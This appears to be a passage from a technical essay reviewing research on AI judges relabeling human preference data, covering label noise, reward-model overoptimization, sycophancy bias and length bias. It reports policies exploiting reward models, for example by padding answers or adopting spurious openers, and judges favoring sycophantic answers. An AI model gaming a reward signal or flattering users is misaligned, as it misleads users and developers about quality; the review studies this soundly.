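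A judge can also make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a catalog of 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers, and kept 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote scoring rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each value, and trained a small Llama model on a judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the emphasizing rubrics. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment used one small model and values selected to produce the effect, so it doesn't measure how sycophantic an ordinary judge is. But given this result, it's unsafe to assume that an AI judge doesn't favor sycophantic answers, particularly if its prompt emphasizes warmth or support.

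### What audits count as a mistake

Yeh and colleagues began their audit by having eight highly ranked reward models score both answers in each pair of the Anthropic dialogues. In 7.1% of pairs, no model gave the rater's chosen answer the higher score, and in another 18.7% only one to three did. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign that over a quarter of the dataset is unreliable, but at this stage of the audit the only evidence against the raters is that models disagree with them.

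The eight verdicts are also less independent than they seem. At least six of the models were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, so any bias in GPT-4's scores could have affected most of the votes at once.

Yeh and colleagues then brought in people. They sorted the pairs into four groups by how many reward models agreed with the label, and three annotators reviewed 40 pairs from each group. Unlike the original raters, the annotators could answer that both responses were good or both bad. From the verdicts and written explanations, Yeh and colleagues identified six causes of unreliable labels:

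| Cause | No reward model agreed with the label | Both answers bad | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The 64% covers only pairs whose label no reward model agreed with and most of the annotators also opposed. Even if it held for every pair whose label no reward model agreed with, the mistakes among them would make up about 4.5% of the dataset. Other groups of pairs would add some more, but a quarter of the data is far too high an estimate of human error. The sample is also very small, and the mistakes are judged by the opinion of three new annotators, as in the funeral example, since the original raters had no chance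 to reconsider.

Most of the remaining causes of disagreement are not rater errors. Raters differ in how much they value a direct answer over a follow-up question. When both answers are harmful or irrelevant, a rater who must choose can only guess.

When cleaning the data, however, Yeh and colleagues reversed every label that no reward model had agreed with, thereby treating disagreement with the models as human error. They also deleted harmlessness pairs with low agreement. GPT-4o rated the model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. A separate reward model gave the cleaned-data model's answers an average score of 7.32, compared with 5.30 for the other model's.

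But reversing all the labels with no agreement or low agreement scored slightly higher still, at 7.40. The audit had found that many low-agreement pairs were matters of taste or had two bad answers. Reversing those labels shouldn't raise a score that measures only corrected mistakes, so the grading model probably shared some of the eight models' preferences.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, relabeled 720 pairs from the Anthropic dialogues without treating anyone's labels as correct. Two graduate students, from a group of 33, labeled each pair. Each student labeled their pairs twice, once by rating each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two answers. The result could be a win for either answer or no preference.

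A student's results for the same pair in the two formats matched only 60% of the time. Two students who chose between the same answers agreed 59% of the time. Most of a student's mismatches involved "no preference" in one of the formats, and the student reversed a preference in 12% of cases. Part of this is presumably random inconsistency. Huang, Zong and colleagues also worry about inconsistency in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, because DPO treats pairs that raters disagree on the same as pairs they agree on unanimously. But the format also seems to matter. If a rater's view changes with how the question is put, there may be no single answer to what they would say on reflection.

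Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models of up to 8 billion parameters label the pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in the most disputed pairs was 0.25 between the students' two formats and below 0.07 between students and models. The models were too small to represent a strong judge, and when prompted for ratings or choices, their labels correlated with the students' at 0.25 at best. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using disagreement among models to find the pairs on which human tastes differ.

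### Recording whether a pair has a right answer

If facts settle some pairs and taste settles others, it makes sense to record which is which. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this while cleaning 40 million public preference pairs for Skywork AI. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, language models labeled each pair with the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what users would want from a good answer, and a guideline for choosing between its two answers. The models labeled about 75% of pairs as objective and 74% as low in controversy. When people checked 500 pairs, they agreed with 87% of the objectivity labels and 91% of the controversy labels.

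Human annotators then labeled a smaller set with great care. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI run any code. They could consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. These checked labels served two purposes. They showed where the current reward model went wrong, so that the judges could label more pairs of that kind. The worse the model did on a checked pair, the more similar pairs the system fetched:

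$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct label, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the model is wrong, the system fetches eight pairs, and if it is right with a probability of 0.8, two. The checked labels also guided the judges directly. Before labeling a pair, each judge saw up to eight similar pairs with their human-verified labels, and the system then combined the verdicts of several models.

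Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of this method separately in the first round. Filtering by judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the judges similar human-verified pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with judging without them.

In another test, the same annotators worked under three conditions. Labels they gave after reading only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also had the notes on each pair, and 74.2 when they followed the full protocol, including the search engine and other tools. The annotators labeled different pairs each time, which alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. The final gain of 2.1 points is much larger, which suggests that unaided labels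 contain errors that careful checking removes. The smaller gain from the notes may have another cause, because annotators also learn from the notes whose taste to follow.

The researchers also compared several ways of labeling with the checked labels:

| Agreement with the checked labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
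| Judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Judges with human curation and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

On objective pairs, people working without AI tools disagreed with the checked label 19% of the time, and the judges alone disagreed with it 25% of the time. Pairs on which both match the checked label count equally towards both agreement rates, so the share on which only the person matches must be 6 percentage points larger than the share on which only the judge does. If the two disagreed on 30% of objective pairs, for example, replacing the person's labels with the judge's would correct the label on 12% of the pairs and make it wrong on another 18%. On subjective pairs, the difference is 13 points. The judges in this project were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

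The checked labels are not a neutral standard either. Language models drafted the guidelines, and the annotators, who could consult such models, discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that prescribed criteria may leave out minority preferences. When they do, an annotator whose sincere preference differs from the label counts as mistaken.

The finished reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which is almost nine times as large. A version that also trained on reversed labels from the 14 million discarded pairs reached 88.6. Even if most of the reversed labels were corrections, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not verify, the mistakes were mostly not those of human raters. All the pairs with original human labels had gone into the first stage, which covered only about a million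 pairs, so at least nine in ten of the discarded labels had never come from human raters.

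## Consistent labels without better judgment

Relabeling can also remove a fault without correcting any mistake the raters shared. People who compare answers disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. A judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time removes this variation from the data. If the variation was causing the fault, the fault will go away even if the judge shares all the raters' misconceptions.

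### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose raters who pay attention pick the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time, but slips and distraction reverse a quarter of all labels at random. The accurate answer keeps three quarters of its 80% and gains a quarter of the other 20%, so it ends up with 60% + 5% = 65%. In general, if $p$ is its share before the flips and $f$ is the share of labels that flip, its new share is

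$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2f)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Random flips therefore shrink a preference's distance from an even split by a factor of $1-2f$. With $f = 0.25$, the distance halves from 30 percentage points to 15. Most labels still favor the accurate answer, so with unlimited labels a reward model would rank the two answers as before. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the accurate answer's lead in reward would only fall from 1.39 to 0.62.

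A share measured from a limited number of labels has random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Measuring a signal half as large with the same relative precision therefore takes about four times as many labels. The factor is nearly four when the true preference is close to even. For a true preference of 80%, it is about 5.7, because halving the signal lowers the share to 65%, which varies more from sample to sample.

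A weak signal is a problem because a reward model can pick up on many features at once. If 100 pairs each contain one accurate and one inaccurate answer, the accurate answer wins in about 80 of them without flips. An irrelevant feature, such as opening with "Certainly", may also appear in only one answer of each of 100 pairs. The answer with that feature wins in about 50, and the chance that it wins in 80 or more is below one in a billion. With flips, the accurate answer wins in only about 65, and an irrelevant feature has about a one in 570 chance of doing at least as well. Among 1,000 irrelevant features, about two would then match the labels at least as well as accuracy does. The reward model would score them highly, and the policy might learn to open every answer with "Certainly" even though raters had no preference for it.

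Flips also weaken the raters' shared mistakes. Suppose raters would choose the padded answer in 70% of pairs, but flips bring this down to 60%. A judge with the same leaning and no flips would choose it in 70%, and the lead of padded answers would roughly double, from 0.41 points to 0.85. Removing noise should therefore make a fault worse if the raters really favored it. It can cure only faults that arose by chance or that preference training should have removed but didn't because the signal was too weak. A weak signal may explain the harmful answers in Google's experiment.

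### Overoptimization in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a cheap substitute for crowdworkers so that researchers could test training methods without buying new labels each time. To make the substitute realistic, they had to find out what happens when the labels are too consistent.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write two answers to each of 10,000 other instructions. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then labeled the pairs. From 34 applicants, the researchers had chosen the 16 who agreed with them most on a 25-question test. They later dropped one whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which mildly filtered the human labels for agreement with GPT-4. They listed helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and taste in the instructions, but told the workers to decide by their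 own judgment and preference. A rater following these instructions could still endorse many labels that a judge would reverse.

Dubois and colleagues also gave the same pairs to two kinds of simulated annotator. One was a single GPT-4 prompt with its output randomness turned off. The other was a pool of 13 prompts for GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003. For training, they replaced half of the pool's verdicts with coin tosses. This flips 25% of the labels, since half of the tosses match the original verdict.

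To measure variance, the researchers calculated how often one more label from a source differed from the majority of three others from the same source:

| Source of labels | Agreement with the majority of three crowdworkers | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Another crowdworker | 66% | 0.35 |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.1 |
| Pool of 13 prompts | 65% | 0.26 |
| Pool with 25% of labels flipped | lower | 0.43 |

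The crowdworkers' 0.35 isn't pure noise, because it compares different people and so includes lasting differences in taste.

Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on the labels and optimized against them with three methods: PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm; best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and returns the highest-scoring one; and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on such top-scoring answers. They measured win rates against Davinci003. With both human labels and the pool with flipped labels, the win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, it did not fall. Best-of-1024 sampling also did much better than PPO with those labels, whereas with human labels PPO won 55% of comparisons and best-of-1024 won 51%.

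So a failure that appeared with human labels was gone after relabeling, although the judge agreed with the crowd no more often than another crowdworker did. An agreement rate can't rule out better judgment, so varying the noise directly is more informative. Dubois and colleagues did this using best-of-$n$ sampling. Randomly flipping labels from the single GPT-4 prompt appeared to bring overoptimization back. With the pool of annotators and no flips, the win rate kept rising as $n$ grew, so the flips had more influence than the pool. The win rate declined most when the two were combined.

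This is good evidence that noise alone can cause overoptimization. Random flips favor neither kind of answer, so the failure came and went without any change in the judge's standards. It is weaker evidence about people. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels and chose 25% because it was the smallest of these shares that caused a decline, so it is not an estimate of how often people err. Flipping 25% also gave the pool a higher variance than the crowdworkers' 0.35, so human-level noise may not have been enough. The researchers suggest only that variability partly explains overoptimization with human labels.

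### Who graded the AlpacaFarm policies

In the main comparison, crowdworkers graded the policies trained on crowdworkers' labels, and the GPT-4 prompt graded the policies trained on its own. When the win rate under GPT-4 keeps rising, the answers may be getting better or only moving closer to GPT-4's preferences, and grades from the judge that supplied the labels can't distinguish the two.

The noise experiments have a similar limitation. Their win rates come from simulated annotators, and Dubois and colleagues report no human grading of those models. Random flips made the policies worse according to the simulated annotators, but people might not have noticed the decline. The PPO runs also differed in more than their labels, because the researchers separately tuned the penalty for moving away from the reference model, choosing 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones.

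Crowdworkers did grade one direct comparison:

| Model | Win rate against Davinci003, according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Before preference training | 44% |
| PPO, pool with flipped labels | 43% |

The consistent GPT-4 labels led to a better policy than the pool's noisy ones, although the pool also included weaker models, which may account for part of the gap. But the human labels did best, despite their noise. Their 5-point lead is only suggestive, because each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The graders also came from the same crowd as the original raters, whose taste the human-trained policy had learned. The comparison uses a single early checkpoint from each simulated run, after 30 or 40 steps of PPO, so it can't show whether people would have seen the GPT-4-trained policy decline later.

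AlpacaFarm also suggests that relabeling leaves preferences for length and lists in place. Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated pool did so 64% of the time. For answers with lists, the figures were 69% for crowdworkers and 63% for the simulated pool. With best-of-16 sampling, the average answer grew from 278 characters to 565 with human labels and to 571 with simulated ones. If a developer regards that growth as padding, switching to these simulated labels won't prevent it. Dubois and colleagues don't give separate figures for the single GPT-4 prompt, so its preference for length is unknown.

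The models also still invented facts after preference training. Before it, the model answered the question of who made Berlin by saying that the German people did. The policy trained on human labels wrote a paragraph that called Otto von Bismarck a mayor. The policy trained on the pool's labels wrote a longer paragraph, in which two tribes lived there around 2300 BC and the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". These are single examples, but the researchers say they are unsure whether preference training made the models any more faithful to facts.

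### How often raters repeat their own choices

We can judge whether flips of 25% are realistic by having people label the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Each comparison was between two answers to one of the participant's own past ChatGPT questions, one generated with access to personal memories and one without. Participants preferred the same answer again in 68% of cases. They did so in 74% of cases when they had first called that answer much better, and in 59% when they had called it slightly better.

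If a rater has a settled preference and reports the opposite with probability $f$ each time, independently, the two choices match with probability

$$(1-f)^2 + f^2$$

A match rate of 68% then corresponds to $f = 0.2$. The value of $f$ is about 0.15 for strong preferences and about 0.29 for slight ones. AlpacaFarm's 25% falls within this range. But the sample is small, and chance alone could put the overall figure between about 0.12 and 0.31. Participants could also answer that the two were about the same. Switching to that answer presumably counted as a failure to repeat the choice, although it isn't a reversal.

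The formula assumes that a settled preference underlies the labels and that the flips are random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions both assumptions. It draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. A rater who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, and training on it can be reasonable. However, a rater with no preference still has to choose an answer. The paper also warns against relying on consistency alone, since a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be very consistent but may not be measuring what the developer wanted.

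In tests on two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful then changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added random noise, removing them should have made majorities clearer and reversed only the close ones. A change this large suggests that they also differed systematically from the others in what they judged harmful. If so, an AI judge that makes labels more consistent may also change which preferences the labels reflect, and the two effects will be hard to separate.

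Asking raters whether they stand by their labels may not settle the matter, because they may defend labels they never gave. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers had 50 online workers compare AI answers, secretly swapped four of each person's choices, and asked for a justification. Thirty-nine of the workers noticed none of the swaps. Some justified the answer they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice and still didn't object. A useful check would have raters judge the pair again, with the facts at hand and their earlier label hidden.

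### Unreliable labels on problems with known answers

Answers to math problems can be graded without relying on anyone's preferences. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and checked the final answers against the correct ones. The policy was Mistral 7B. Unreliable labels came from Gemma 2B, a smaller model trained to pick the better of two solutions. Reliable labels came from an oracle that compared each solution with the correct answer.

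With the oracle's labels, DPO worked better as the penalty $\beta$ shrank, because the policy could move further from its flawed starting point. With the small model's labels, a small $\beta$ made the policy less accurate than before, and only a narrow range of stronger penalties helped. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization.

As in AlpacaFarm, overoptimization appeared under one set of labels and not the other. The cause is different, though, because the oracle corrected real mistakes. Ye and colleagues describe the small model's errors as systematic, caused by reasoning failures that recur on similar problems. Overoptimization can therefore disappear either because a judge removed random noise or because it corrected real errors.

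They also tried losses that allow for noisy labels. Label smoothing treats every label as only probably right, which amounts to using the same soft label for all pairs. Robust DPO goes further and tries to cancel the flips. If $L(y_c,y_r)$ is the DPO loss with the recorded label, $L(y_r,y_c)$ the loss with the label reversed and $\varepsilon$ the assumed rate of flips, it uses

$$L_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_c,y_r) - \varepsilon\,L(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

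When labels flip at random at exactly this rate, the average of this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the unflipped labels. In practice, robust DPO did not help. After four rounds, the policy solved 33.9% of problems with it, compared with 34.1% with ordinary DPO and 35.3% with label smoothing. This fits the view that the errors were not random. But the policy had also learned from the small model's faulty solutions before DPO began, and Ye and colleagues mention this as another possible reason.

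The unreliable labels still had some value. The researchers' own method uses comparisons to decide which solutions in the original training data to replace with new ones written by a model, then retrains from scratch. It reached 37.9% with comparisons from the same small model. How a developer uses the labels can matter as much as a moderate change in their quality.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether hurried people behave like a small model. They gave online workers 30 to 60 seconds to compare each pair of answers to everyday instructions, trained Llama 3 70B on the results, and used GPT-4o as the grader. With a small $\beta$, the model improved quickly under DPO and then leveled off. Overall, the results looked more like the simulations with reliable comparisons than those with unreliable ones. They infer that such answers remain fairly easy to compare under time pressure. AlpacaFarm's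 instructions came from the same collection, and its crowdworkers were also expected to need no more than a minute per pair, so haste alone probably didn't make their labels as poor as a small model's. But Ye and colleagues trained only on the 30% of comparisons in which the workers were most confident, which will have removed many of the doubtful ones.

### A consistent labeler with modest accuracy

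Galatolo and Beloucif's linear probe comes close to pure consistency without better judgment, since it applies one fixed rule learned from 500 human labels. Its 50,000 labels did worse than the original labels under DPO. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the number of original labels needed to match them was between about 1,000 and 2,500.

A calculation that assumes random flips gives almost the same result. For pairs close to even, flipping a share $f$ of the labels reduces their value by a factor of $(1-2f)^2$. The probe's agreement rate of 57–62% puts $f$ between 0.38 and 0.43, so 50,000 of its labels should be worth roughly 1,000 to 2,900 originals. This estimate is crude, and the match may be partly luck. Taken at face value, it means that the probe's labels did about as well under DPO as original labels with the same share flipped at random, so their consistency brought no benefit.

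The gap between the two label sets also depended partly on how strongly DPO fit doubtful labels. In the smallest model, the policy trained on the probe's labels lost 63% of comparisons with the original-label policy and won 17%. With the same labels but label smoothing of 0.25, it lost 40% and won 25%. With smoothing of 0.4, it lost 33% and won 25%, and the rest were ties.

The reversal under IPO was large when people compared policies based on Llama 3.2 3B. The probe's version won 76% of comparisons against the original-label version under IPO and lost 19%, while under DPO it won 21% and lost 65%. The human samples were small, and the IPO percentages correspond to 16 wins, 4 losses and a tie, or a multiple of these, but even 16 wins to 4 would be unlikely by chance.

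IPO responds to inconsistency in a particular way. If raters choose one answer with probability $p$, the IPO loss is lowest at

$$h = \frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$$

where $h$ is again the gap between the two answers' log ratios. Contradictory labels on similar pairs therefore pull the target towards zero, and a source that always decides the same way keeps it at its full size. This could explain why consistent labels had a stronger effect under IPO, but a stronger effect isn't necessarily a better one. Random labels have $p = 0.5$ and a target of zero, so they should leave the policy close to where it started. On UltraFeedback and Nectar, another dataset with AI labels, Galatolo and Beloucif's grading model nevertheless preferred the policy trained on random labels to the one trained on the probe's labels in all ten IPO comparisons, as it had for two of the five models on the Anthropic dialogues.

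## Length: how judges and humans differ

A judge that labels consistently also applies its own tendencies consistently, and researchers have long suspected AI judges of favoring long answers. This suspicion combines three claims that need separate evidence. A judge may choose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, it may do so even when the extra words make the answer no better, and it may overvalue length more than human raters do. Relabeling adds a length bias to the data only if the third claim is true.

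A judge that often chooses the longer answer may be right to do so. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored long-form answers on nine qualities and used the scores to predict which answer people had preferred. Coherence and completeness contributed most to the predictions, and a complete answer usually takes more words. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), earlier work on AI judges found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. But that work used a statistical measure of information, which irrelevant detail may also increase. The length correction in Google's study has a related weakness, since it removes the effect of useful length along with that of padding.

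### GPT-4 and human choices of the shorter answer

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) first tested GPT-4 on its own. They had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when that answer was much longer. But they point out that the longer answers may have been better.

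In the Anthropic dialogues, GPT-4 mostly agreed with the human label when the rater had chosen the longer answer. When the rater had chosen the shorter one, agreement was low, because GPT-4 still tended to pick the longer answer. The raters also favored longer answers overall, so GPT-4 seemed to have a stronger version of the same preference.

To put a number on this, Saito and colleagues call the two answers 0 and 1. Let $Y$ be the answer the rater chose, $Y'$ the one the judge chose, and $S$ the longer of the two. Their score for verbosity bias is

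$$P(Y' = 1-Y \mid S = 1-Y) \;-\; P(Y' = 1-Y \mid S = Y)$$

The length bias score is how often the judge disagrees with raters who chose the shorter answer, minus how often it disagrees with raters who chose the longer one. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, and one that always picks the shorter scores −1. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The score ignores how much the answers differ in length, so it can miss a bias that changes with that difference.

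Saito and colleagues deliberately used human labels as the standard. In their view, a judge that replaces raters only has to reach the same verdicts, whether or not the longer answers are more helpful. That is reasonable for a developer who wants a cheap substitute for the raters, but the score misleads one who suspects the raters of errors, because every correction of a human error counts as a mistake by the judge.

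### What a perfect judge would score

Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 65% of 400 pairs, and raters pick the worse answer in a random 25% of pairs. The judge always picks the better answer.

| | Rater chose the longer answer | Rater chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better (260 pairs) | 195 | 65 |
| Shorter answer is better (140 pairs) | 35 | 105 |
| Judge agrees with the rater | 195 of 230 (85%) | 105 of 170 (62%) |

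The judge has no preference for longer answers, yet it appears biased by 23 percentage points. The longer answer is usually better, so a rater who chooses the shorter one is more likely to be mistaken, and the judge is more likely to disagree with that rater.

In general, if the longer answer is better in a share $q$ of pairs and raters err at random in a share $f$, a perfect judge scores

$$\frac{qf}{qf + (1-q)(1-f)} \;-\; \frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f + q(1-f)}$$

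This is zero only if raters never err or if longer and shorter answers are better equally often. An error rate of 25% is plausible for the Anthropic dialogues. Two raters who each err that often would agree on 62.5% of pairs, and actual raters agree on about 63%, although some of their disagreement is surely a matter of taste. At that error rate, a perfect judge would match GPT-4's score if the longer answer were better in 71% of pairs. Saito and colleagues did not measure that share independently, so GPT-4's score could reflect a strong length bias or none.

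The difference between the two judges is better evidence. If a judge without a length bias makes random mistakes in a share $g$ of pairs, its score is multiplied by $1-2g$. A less accurate judge should therefore score lower, but GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on the same data. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have been the more accurate of the two, so it probably favored longer answers, or something correlated with length, more than GPT-4 did.

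Replacing the raters' labels with the perfect judge's could also make a policy's answers longer in this example, because the judge chooses the longer answer in 65% of pairs and the raters in 57.5%. A developer might then wrongly conclude that the judge has a length bias.

### Judges on padded answers

One way around the problem is to add words that contribute nothing and see whether the judge's verdict changes. In an early test that Saito and colleagues describe, researchers lengthened lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the repetitive list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%.

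Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried padding on newer models. In each of 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge was supposed to declare a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter:

| Judge | Score on padded pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
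| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to 0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the padded answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable preference. One summary line in the paper contradicts these more detailed results, saying that all five judges preferred the shorter answers. The detailed results also depend on the assumption that the added text was worthless.

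Soumik included another 25 pairs in which one answer had been cut off. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 don't simply prefer short answers. The result is little evidence about Llama and the Gemini models, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would also have chosen the complete one.

Two developers who relabel the same data with different judges could therefore see padding change in opposite directions. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not hold for newer judges. Soumik also didn't have people label the padded pairs, so even Llama's preference for padding could be weaker than that of the human raters it might replace.

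### How much human ratings depend on length

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured this in PRISM, the feedback dataset that the South African example comes from. They analyzed 29,347 answers by 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Each person rated up to four answers to the same opening prompt. The researchers compared these answers, accounting for which model wrote them and where they appeared on the screen.

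Length was the strongest predictor among the twelve text features measured. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. The next strongest predictor was relevance to the prompt, at 3.69 points. Later in the conversations, when people compared two answers from the same model, the effect of length fell to 1.84 points but remained clear.

PRISM's answers were short, with a median of 57 words, so many of the longer ones probably contained something useful. Participants also seem to have known what they wanted. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings, and those who had asked for more detail gave it more. The coding rules detected requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from 7%. Participants would presumably keep much of this taste for length if they reconsidered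 their ratings, which makes it a rater preference.

Participants also rated longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names hardly affected that impression. A longer answer with the same density contains more facts in total, so the impression may be correct. But Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were true, and a rater who takes length as a sign of accuracy could be wrong about many of them.

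The ratings date from late 2023, and the length of the answers varies along with everything else about them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the length deliberately. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate), with prompts that asked for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. Practicing lawyers compared the documents in pairs and chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

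In these pairs, however, the document from the higher level was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones by about as much as the old versions had been shorter. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version of the weaker one would have about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 such pairs:

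| Lawyers' choice of the excellent document | When it was longer | When it was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Against intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Against good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

After the reversal, the lawyers more often chose the document that the prompt had designed to be worse. Yang and colleagues divide the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that goes with everything else, and assume that the reversal changes only the sign of $L$:

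$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving for the two parts gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ = 7.0. About 66% of the lawyers' preference for the excellent documents is therefore associated with length, though the confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

Not all of $L$ is bias, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A legal memo that triples in length may cover points the old version left out, and a lawyer may have good reason to prefer it. The amount of extra length also mattered little in the original comparisons. Lawyers chose the document from the higher level in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences in word count, and in 65.7% of those with the largest. They may have taken greater length as a sign of care, without giving much weight to how much longer the document was.

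The participants were practicing lawyers, so a preference for length isn't limited to crowdworkers. But they worked quickly, with a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison in the original study, and Yang and colleagues say this speed may come partly from shortcuts such as favoring the longer document. The study can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have relied on length more than the lawyers did, because it judged the original documents but not the reversed pairs.

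### Judges and people on the same answers

In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred the longer answer about equally often. The more recent *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that hold spoken conversations, reports a length bias of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for human judges, which is direct evidence that the AI judges chose longer responses more often than people did.

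Whether the judges overvalued length more than people did is less certain, because noise in the human choices could explain the gap. If people and judges had the same underlying leaning of 17.3%, random flips in about 13% of the human choices would lower the human figure to 12.9%. Several estimates of how often raters contradict themselves are higher than 13%.

*AudioJudge* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using only pairs of spoken answers that people had rated equally good and whose transcripts differed in length by at least five tokens. Every audio model tested showed a statistically significant preference for the longer answer. If the human ratings were correct, the models favored longer answers that were no better than the shorter ones.

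But ties are noisy too. A rater may call two answers equal because they are, or because the rater missed what the longer one added. The selection also excludes every pair in which the human raters favored the longer answer. A second group of people rating the same pairs might also lean towards the longer answers, so only a comparison with such a group could show that the models lean further than people do.

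The judges' bias toward longer answers had little practical effect in AudioJudge. Tied pairs made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias did not favor particular models, so the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. The bias matters more in training, where the answers aren't fixed and a policy can learn to exploit it by writing longer ones.

### Longer outputs from a judge's labels

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on a trained policy while keeping the answers fixed. The data contained about 265,000 pairs of answers, each with one from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A rule always marked the larger model's answer as better. GPT-4o then relabeled the pairs and agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them.

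They used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, an early stage of Tülu 3, on each set of labels:

| Benchmark score | Before DPO | Rule | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
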